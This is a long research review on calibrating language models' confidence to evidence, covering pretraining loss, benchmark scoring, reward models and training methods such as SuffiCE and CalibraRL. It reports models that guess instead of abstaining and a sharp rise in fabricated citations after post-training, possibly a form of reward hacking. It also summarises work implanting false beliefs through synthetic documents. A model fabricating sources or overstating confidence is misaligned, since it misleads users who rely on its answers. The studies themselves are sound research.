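Token probabilities have a different problem as a measure of credence, because they apply to words rather than claims. To measure a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, we could add up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and other words for agreement, then divide by the total for agreement and disagreement. This leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. A model may also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently.

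Newer experiments can narrow these gaps. The swaps and steering described above show that some internal states cause a model to state a particular confidence or to abstain, which is part of what mentalists require. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of wording by treating each answer as a noisy measurement of one underlying belief. For the most capable models it tested, a single estimated state could reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts, with AUCs above 0.90. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of this state.

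Whether such a state is the same kind of thing as a human credence is partly a philosophical question. Someone who defines mental states by the role they play could say that it is, if its role is similar enough. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties the concept of belief to behaviour and distrusts metaphysical claims about what something "is". Coherent behaviour matters a great deal on that approach, while a mentalist would also want to know what produces it. Calibration doesn't depend on this question, because a confidence figure can match the frequency of correct answers whether or not it expresses a belief.

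### Has anyone found a reference class inside a model?

To represent a reference class, a model would need an internal state that identifies the group a case belongs to, encodes how often the outcome occurs in that group, and influences the model's judgment of the case. No experiment described here has found such a state.

The evidence-grade probes come close in one respect, since "claims worded like this one" is a crude reference class. But the probes learned the link between wording and grade from thousands of labelled claims, so the frequencies came from the probes' training and not from the model. The signals for accuracy and stated confidence concern how likely the model's answer is to be right. A model could be equally confident in its answers about a common disease and a rare one, so these signals don't identify a group or indicate how common anything is in it.

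The closest evidence comes from economics. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), simple linear models trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known figures often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's text output, especially less common statistics. In most cases, linear models trained on larger areas also beat the text output on smaller ones. Hidden states therefore contain information about quantities in particular places. But training on known figures also corrects the overall level of the estimates, which language models often get wrong, so part of the improvement may come from those figures. The results also don't show that the language model uses a region's average as a base rate when judging a person who lives there.

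A swap experiment could test this directly. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 20% of another, and a model has learned both figures in training. Its prompt omits these figures and describes someone from the first group who has tested positive on a test with a likelihood ratio of 9. As in the earlier example, the correct probability of disease is 15.5%. Researchers could then replace the hidden state for the first group's name with the one for the second group's name, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the new state encodes the base rate and the model uses it correctly, its estimate should rise to about 69%. Copying in the state for a third group, where the disease also affects 2%, should leave the estimate at 15.5%.

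## What in training and text generation stands in the way?

The usual way of building a language model doesn't directly require it to track how well supported a claim is. Developers first train the model to predict text (*pretraining*), then train it further with rewards and human preferences (*post-training*). The finished model writes its answers one token at a time. At each of these steps, the model's confidence can fail to match the evidence. Researchers have demonstrated some of the obstacles by proof or experiment, while others remain conjectures.

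### Pretraining matches text, not truth

During pretraining, a model *q* assigns probabilities to texts *x* from a training distribution *p*, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the log loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr]$$

The training loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that appeared. The loss does not depend on whether that text is true.

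Suppose ten web pages discuss evening walks. Nine copy the conclusion of one weak study and say that walks "improve" sleep, while the tenth says that they "don't affect" it. If the model gives "improve" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$$

The expected loss is smallest where 0.9/*q* = 0.1/(1 − *q*), so the best prediction is *q* = 0.9. This prediction stays at 90% whether the study had 20 participants or 20,000, and whether the nine pages report one study or nine.

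That result follows mathematically for a model that fits the text perfectly, but real models also generalise from one text to another, which might favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one from an error generator. The table shows the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

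| Type of error | 3.5M parameters | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 43.5% | 45.8% | 46.4% | 48.8% |

The smallest models scored low on random mistakes partly because they gave probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. The largest model modestly favoured the truth over random mistakes, but no model favoured it over the consistent false rule. The scores just below 50% mostly reflect the false solutions' shorter length. A false claim copied from one website to another is more like the consistent false rule than like random mistakes.

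Random mistakes also do less harm because they split the probability among many wrong answers. If a correct answer has 50% and ten different wrong answers have 5% each, a model that picks the most probable answer will be right. A model that only matches frequencies can therefore appear to favour the truth. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution with only one wrong solution, the largest model favoured the correct one in 87% of pairs.

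The experiment shows the problem only in small models, and even these slightly favored the truth over a false rule of another kind. Nobody has measured how much of the effect remains in the leading models, which learn from far more varied text.

Predicting text may also reward knowledge of the truth. If false statements cluster in the same documents, a model that recognises one can better predict the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) looked for such clustering in news articles. About 2.1% of the events mentioned were labelled "certain-false", and pairs of these events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict, so one such event raises the probability that another event in the article has that label from 2.1% to about 4.3%. But labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as real. An article that correctly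 denies a rumour can contain "false" events without making any false claims, so this is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that as pretraining continues, models switch back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true, rather than steadily getting better at telling them apart. The researchers showed models obvious cases, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year.

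Perfectly accurate training text wouldn't remove every error either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, but "was born on" is nearly always followed by a date, a model that imitates the text will write a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The bound uses this share because it is a standard estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in training.

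This bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text. A model can avoid the bound by writing "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in that text, so the proof applies to pretrained models, not finished assistants.

### Documents lose their sources

In pretraining, every passage slightly changes the same set of weights, and the software keeps no list of which documents contributed to which claim. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that one therefore can't look up the records behind a number that a model states. Statistical methods can only estimate which inputs influenced the number.

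They also argue that no model can recover information that a description leaves out. If a news story says "a study found" without giving the number of participants, a model can't learn that number from the story. This is correct for a single story, but a model may also have read the study. All three authors are affiliated with a company developing an alternative kind of model, and they argue mostly from theory.

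A model could still learn that some kinds of source are reliable without keeping a record for each claim. *Taken out of context* (2023) showed this on a small scale. The researchers trained models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". The training data also included examples without a source, which matched TechNews in, for example, 75% or 90% of cases. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar effect.

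Larger models also seem to agree more with trusted publishers. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of different-sized versions of Google's PaLM-2 with the verdicts of fact-checkers. Agreement rose from near chance in small versions to as much as 80% in large ones. This doesn't prove that the models had learned whom to trust, because many other pages may repeat a fact-checker's verdict.

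What a model learns about sources may also be too weak to outweigh many documents that agree. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained models applied the claims to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended them against another model's arguments. Belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, was less robust. Documents with a warning that they were false still raised belief in the claim, though by less.

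Experiments have shown that models can learn which sources to trust, and also that repetition can implant a false belief. How these effects combine across the whole web is unknown. A single trust rating per source would not be enough. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility depends on the claim, which is another version of the reference class problem. For example, a newspaper may be reliable on elections but not on nutrition.

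Models can misuse a source's record even when the prompt states it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from an adviser with a stated accuracy. With four options, let the accuracy be *r*, and suppose an adviser who is wrong is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the advice multiplies the odds of the named option against any other by

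$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

Advice with 25% accuracy gives a factor of 1, so it should have no effect. Advice with 0% accuracy rules out the option it names. But the Gemma and Qwen models in the experiment moved substantially towards the advice in both cases.

### Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is always better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong marking.

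Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 20% guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, an answer with a 75% chance breaks even, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The formula gives 3.)

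The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how ordinary marking can discourage an improvement. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions. In a second condition, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The net score deducts one point per error, so the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

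| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones for every model, yet a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank each model lower for using it. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more of these questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

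The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause models to guess. They would do so only if developers train or select models for high scores on them. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this, which is plausible, but the experiment compares scoring rules on finished models without changing their training.

Training can make a model more likely to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment in which the reward no longer treated an admission of uncertainty as an error. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55% of the questions in one trivia test, mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, because it only computes the next token. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and a change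 in reward can make it more likely whether or not we call that a choice.

Another objection is that errors are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions conflict only if abstaining counts as an error.

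If models guess because they assume wrong answers carry no penalty, telling them about a penalty should help. In the journal experiment, models abstained more often at higher thresholds, and a stated penalty of one point raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to penalties. They told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for an error. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost everything. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above 10/11, or 91%, and nine of the ten models stated an average confidence below that. Instructing the models to use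 their confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect. Scores improved when a program applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, so the stated confidence contained information that the models did not use in their decisions.

The two experiments used different models and questions, which may explain why one found an effect of the stated penalty and the other found hardly any. Both found that models answer too often when wrong answers carry a large penalty. Training that marks answers right or wrong could explain this habit, but so could training that rewards helpfulness. The habit is also not easy to train away. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

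### Rewards can favour a confident answer

Developers base rewards on people's preferences between answers as well as on tests with known answers. They often train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. If raters prefer confident answers to cautious ones, this training will make models sound more confident without making them more accurate.

The evidence for this is suggestive. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which is related to preferring confident answers but not the same. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favour longer answers and often accept fluent errors. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Leng and colleagues suggesting that this kind of training can reward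 confident rhetoric regardless of accuracy.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) ran a more direct, preregistered test. Fake references are a useful case because a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell them from real ones. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the pretrained ones.

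Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations, but not on whether the citations were real. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counted citations without checking them would therefore reward the models that invent them.

But the results contradicted Naboulsi's registered prediction that, if rewards had taught models to fabricate, the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting. Models may instead have invented references because post-training made them follow instructions, including instructions to provide sources. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that testing it would require changing the reward during training.

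Rewards can worsen calibration even if nobody prefers a confident tone. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, B is the right answer to a certain kind of question 60% of the time and C is right 40% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 60%. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer and gives B with probability *q*, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

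This is highest at *q* = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the token probability of B towards 100%, even though B is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model.

This could explain why GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before post-training but much less so afterwards. The decline is well documented, but no one knows how much of it came from this mechanism and how much from raters' tastes.

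### A sentence comes before its support

When a model writes "Evening walks improve sleep because…", it commits to "improve" before writing any reasons. If the reasons are weak, it can't go back and change the verb to "may improve". It can add a caveat later, but it can also rationalise the claim.

Researchers disagree about whether this order is a serious obstacle. In principle, a model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over texts, including one in which every verb matches the strength of the evidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider word-by-word writing no more significant than people speaking one word at a time. However, a real model may not be able to examine the support for a claim in the limited computation it does before each token.

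An example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that working through a question before answering can help. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word first and correctly counted one D. R1 also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling the word first.

### Long answers mix strong and weak claims

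A long answer may contain a well-established fact, a finding from one small trial and a guess, all in the same tone. One confidence figure can't describe all three. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who sees only "95% confident" can't tell whether it refers to each claim or to the whole answer.

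Researchers have therefore begun to score each part of an answer separately. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimates a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradict the sentence, so a myth that the model repeats every time gets a confidence score of 100%, however little evidence there is for it.

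Developers could use such scores to remove the least certain claims, but that fails when the answer contains only one claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead makes an uncertain claim less specific. The method samples many answers, groups those with the same meaning, and starts with the most common group. It then adds other groups, closest in meaning first, and has a language model write a statement that covers all the groups included so far.

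A model asked for the largest US city might usually answer "Los Angeles" but sometimes "New York" or "Chicago". "Los Angeles" is wrong, but the broader claim that the city is on the coast, which covers both Los Angeles and New York, is true. Broadening answers in this way let a model with 7 billion parameters give a larger share of true answers than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions. One drawback is that broader answers are less useful, since "a coastal city" is little help to someone who wanted a name.

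Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to decide how vague a claim must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy. That accuracy is guaranteed only on average over similar questions, so the guarantee may fail for a narrower reference class. These methods show that it is feasible to estimate confidence for individual claims, but they measure the model's confidence in a claim, not how many studies support it.

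### Words for uncertainty have no fixed value

Even a model with a perfect probability estimate for each claim would have to put it into words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people use words for probability. People use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were described as equally prevalent. Speakers also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as politeness towards a boss.

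A reader familiar with a model could still learn what "likely" means for that model if it used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each uncertainty marker, such as "I think" or "it is likely", they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, using the repeated answers described above. They then checked how closely this average matched the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker.

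The table gives results for four of the models, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the markers' values within a task, divided by their mean, so a low spread means that different markers express nearly the same confidence.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Spread between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
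| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A marker's meaning was fairly stable within a task but shifted between tasks, especially for GPT-5 and Llama. The markers were also hard to tell apart. If GPT-5's markers correspond to an average confidence of 80%, a spread of 0.16 means a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, only slightly more than the typical error within a single task.

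Models ranked the markers in a fairly similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a marker, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but may learn little from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly".

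Some of the shift between tasks may be similar to what people do. For most models, the same marker went with higher confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate, just as people read "possible" as more probable for common events. But a reader who doesn't know how difficult a question is for the model can't adjust their reading of the marker to match.

Many answers contain no hedge. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer.

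Readers notice how assertive a model sounds, but its tone can be a poor guide to its certainty. Ghafouri and colleagues compared a model's internal certainty with human ratings of how assertive its explanations of political fact-checks sounded. The two were only weakly related.

According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers are more persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. A rater who compares two answers once may reward the confident one before discovering the mistake, so developers could have to choose between better ratings and more lasting trust. But the research concerns trust between people and may not fully apply to chatbots.

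Numbers are less ambiguous than words for expressing confidence, and listeners tend to prefer them, although speakers tend to prefer words. But people usually treat a multiple of five as rounded and a number such as 52 as precise. A chatbot that states "73%" may therefore suggest a precise calculation when it has only generated a plausible number.

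## Can models be trained to match confidence to evidence?

Leading developers say they want their models to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values around which the company reorganised the spec in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In its constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence.

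Models can fall short of these goals. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The goal of calibration also doesn't settle which questions a model should be calibrated on, how large an error is acceptable, or how the model should tell users how much evidence supports a claim. To train a model, developers first have to turn the goal into a score.

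### A reward for honest confidence

A reward that counts only right answers encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a guess pays only if the model admits it is guessing. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

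which is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error that the Brier score uses. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and it can then expect *p*². For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

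| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | −0.05 |
| 100% | −0.60 |

Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would not be true if the reward were based on squared error alone. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer could then average −0.24 with that answer, but it could get 0, the highest possible reward, by writing an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods rewarded only calibration and so risked encouraging such answers.

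They also prove that not every proper scoring rule is safe to add. With log loss instead of squared error, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the absurd answer would again score higher. Squared error works because its penalty never exceeds the one point that a right answer earns.

This reward doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right still gets slightly more reward than no answer, whereas a test that deducts points for errors would make declining the better choice. The reward also applies only to the model's stated confidence. The model gets the most reward by always giving its best answer, so training can still push token probabilities towards 100%.

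### Results and transfer

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires two facts from different paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of the relevant paragraphs and left irrelevant ones in, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

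| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: correct | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

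With the ordinary reward, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers, both on HotpotQA (37%) and on the other tests (46%). A model that always stated 100% confidence would produce these figures. The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy.

The improvement partly carried over to the other tests. The AUROC there was 0.68, compared with 0.50 (chance) for the ordinary reward, so the stated confidence helped identify wrong answers. But an average error of 21 points is still large. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them also often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

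A similar experiment with maths problems was less favourable. The new reward reduced the calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model did equally well. On other subjects, the error was 0.25 with the new reward and 0.49 with the ordinary one. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty reached 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

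Part of the benefit might have come from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on the ordinary reward. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt.

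### The same question with different evidence

A low calibration error doesn't prove that confidence follows the evidence. Suppose a model diagnoses patients correctly 10% of the time from the medical history alone, and 90% of the time when it also sees a biopsy. If the two situations are equally common and it states 50% confidence in both, it is perfectly calibrated on average, even though its confidence doesn't change when it sees the biopsy.

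Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call for *evidence-state calibration*, which rules this out. An evidence state *x* is a question together with whatever evidence the model has at that moment. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's chance of answering correctly from that state, and *c*(*x*) its confidence before it answers. There are two criteria:

- **Calibration.** Among all states with the same confidence, the average chance of success equals that confidence.
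- **Evidence sensitivity.** When the evidence for one question changes from *x* to *x*′, confidence changes as much as the chance of success does:

$$c(x') - c(x) \approx p(x') - p(x)$$

The model in the biopsy example meets the first criterion but fails the second, because its confidence should have risen by 80 points and did not change.

Li and colleagues built a training method around these criteria, called SuffiCE:

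1. Take a question and prepare several versions with different parts of the evidence.
2. Have the model answer each version ten times, and record the share of right answers.
3. Show a copy of the model one version and ask whether the information is enough, with A for "answer now" and S for "seek more".
4. Read the probabilities of A and S, and adjust the copy until the probability of A matches the share recorded in step 2.

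If seven of the model's ten answers were right, the target for A is 70%. The copy isn't told which version it has been given, so it has to judge from the content.

The researchers tested four models on real emergency admissions (MIMIC), cases from a medical licensing exam (MedQA), and questions that link three facts from Wikipedia (MuSiQue). The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B. The Brier scores compare confidence with the share of correct answers in ten attempts, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores. The last two columns give the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success when the model receives more evidence.

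| Test | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, rescaled | Brier score, SuffiCE | Correlation of changes, untrained | Correlation of changes, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Training reduced the Brier score by up to 60%, though much of that came from correcting the general level of confidence. In the two cases with a 60% reduction, both for Qwen3.5-9B, rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieved more than four fifths of the improvement. Rescaling can't make a model identify which evidence matters, so the correlations are a better test of the method. They improved greatly on MuSiQue but only modestly on the medical cases.

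One MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. The model needs one paragraph to identify the religion, another to identify the convert and a third to find the arbitrator. On questions of this type, the untrained model's confidence averaged 71% after the first two paragraphs, but it was right only 6% of the time. SuffiCE lowered the average confidence to 16%. Every version with paragraphs had three, including irrelevant ones where needed to reach that number, so the model couldn't succeed by judging the amount of text.

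In a case from MedQA, a newborn boy has a bowel disorder that only a biopsy can confirm:

| Evidence shown | Right answers in ten | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

SuffiCE correctly treated the biopsy as decisive, but its confidence was 30 points too high with the history alone and barely changed when the X-ray was added.

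The method transfers unevenly. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC, it ranked easy and hard cases better than before, with an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.69, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The model was right about half the time on MedQA and 81% of the time on MIMIC, but its confidence on MIMIC stayed near the MedQA level. It had learned the base rate of one reference class and applied it to another. Multicalibration could correct this error, but only with recorded results from the new class.

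SuffiCE also doesn't seem to depend on knowledge that only the answering model has. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict the success of a different model, Kimi K2.6. Qwen did about as well as Kimi trained to predict its own success.

### Training on retrieved documents

SuffiCE leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a copy to estimate confidence. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the answering model itself, which works from retrieved documents that may be unhelpful. The model can answer or say "I don't know". A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, with a further deduction of half the squared error of its confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.41, while one at 30% scores −1.05. Confidence here is the average token probability, not a figure the model states.

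The reward for "I don't know" depends on how the model does when it tries the same question. During training the model responds to each question several times. Zhang and colleagues start from a uniform prior on its accuracy, update it with the right and wrong answers, and calculate the probability that the accuracy is below one half. With their default settings,

$$\text{reward for abstaining} = P(\text{accuracy} < \tfrac12 \mid \text{answers so far}) - \tfrac12$$

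After one wrong answer and no right ones, this probability is 75%, so abstaining earns 0.25. After four wrong answers and no right ones, it is 97%, and abstaining earns 0.47. The success rate is zero in both cases, but four failures are more evidence than one. This is one of the few training methods in which the weight of evidence directly affects the reward, though the evidence is about the model's reliability, not the claim itself.

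Zhang and colleagues report that CalibraRL reduced average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. They measure this error only on questions the model answers, so the model could also reduce it by declining questions on which it used to be overconfident, without changing its confidence in the remaining answers.

CalibraRL teaches a model when to decline to answer with the documents it has, but it doesn't check whether the model's confidence changes by the right amount when those documents change. SuffiCE is designed for that. It varies which helpful passages are present and adds irrelevant ones, but it doesn't add false ones, so it hasn't been shown to fix models' overconfidence when a misleading web page contradicts a correct one.

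### What confidence training teaches

To predict its own accuracy, a model might learn that it is good at geography and bad at pharmacology, or it might learn to detect when it has several competing answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates which of these happens.

Researchers trained ten small open models to estimate the probability that they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories that were absent from the training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, but the first figure used the confidence that the models stated in text, while the second used confidence read from a probe.

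Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, a measure of how strongly a model favours one option. If a question has *M* options and the model gives option *i* a probability of *P*ᵢ, the measure is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i P_i \log P_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it is certain of one. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88, whichever option is right. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if another is.

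On medical questions about new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their confidence tracked consistency instead. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy.

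Yax and colleagues explain this by distance from the training data. A model can learn its own track record on questions close to that data, much as an outside observer could. That record is no guide on questions far from the data, so the model relies instead on how settled its answer is.

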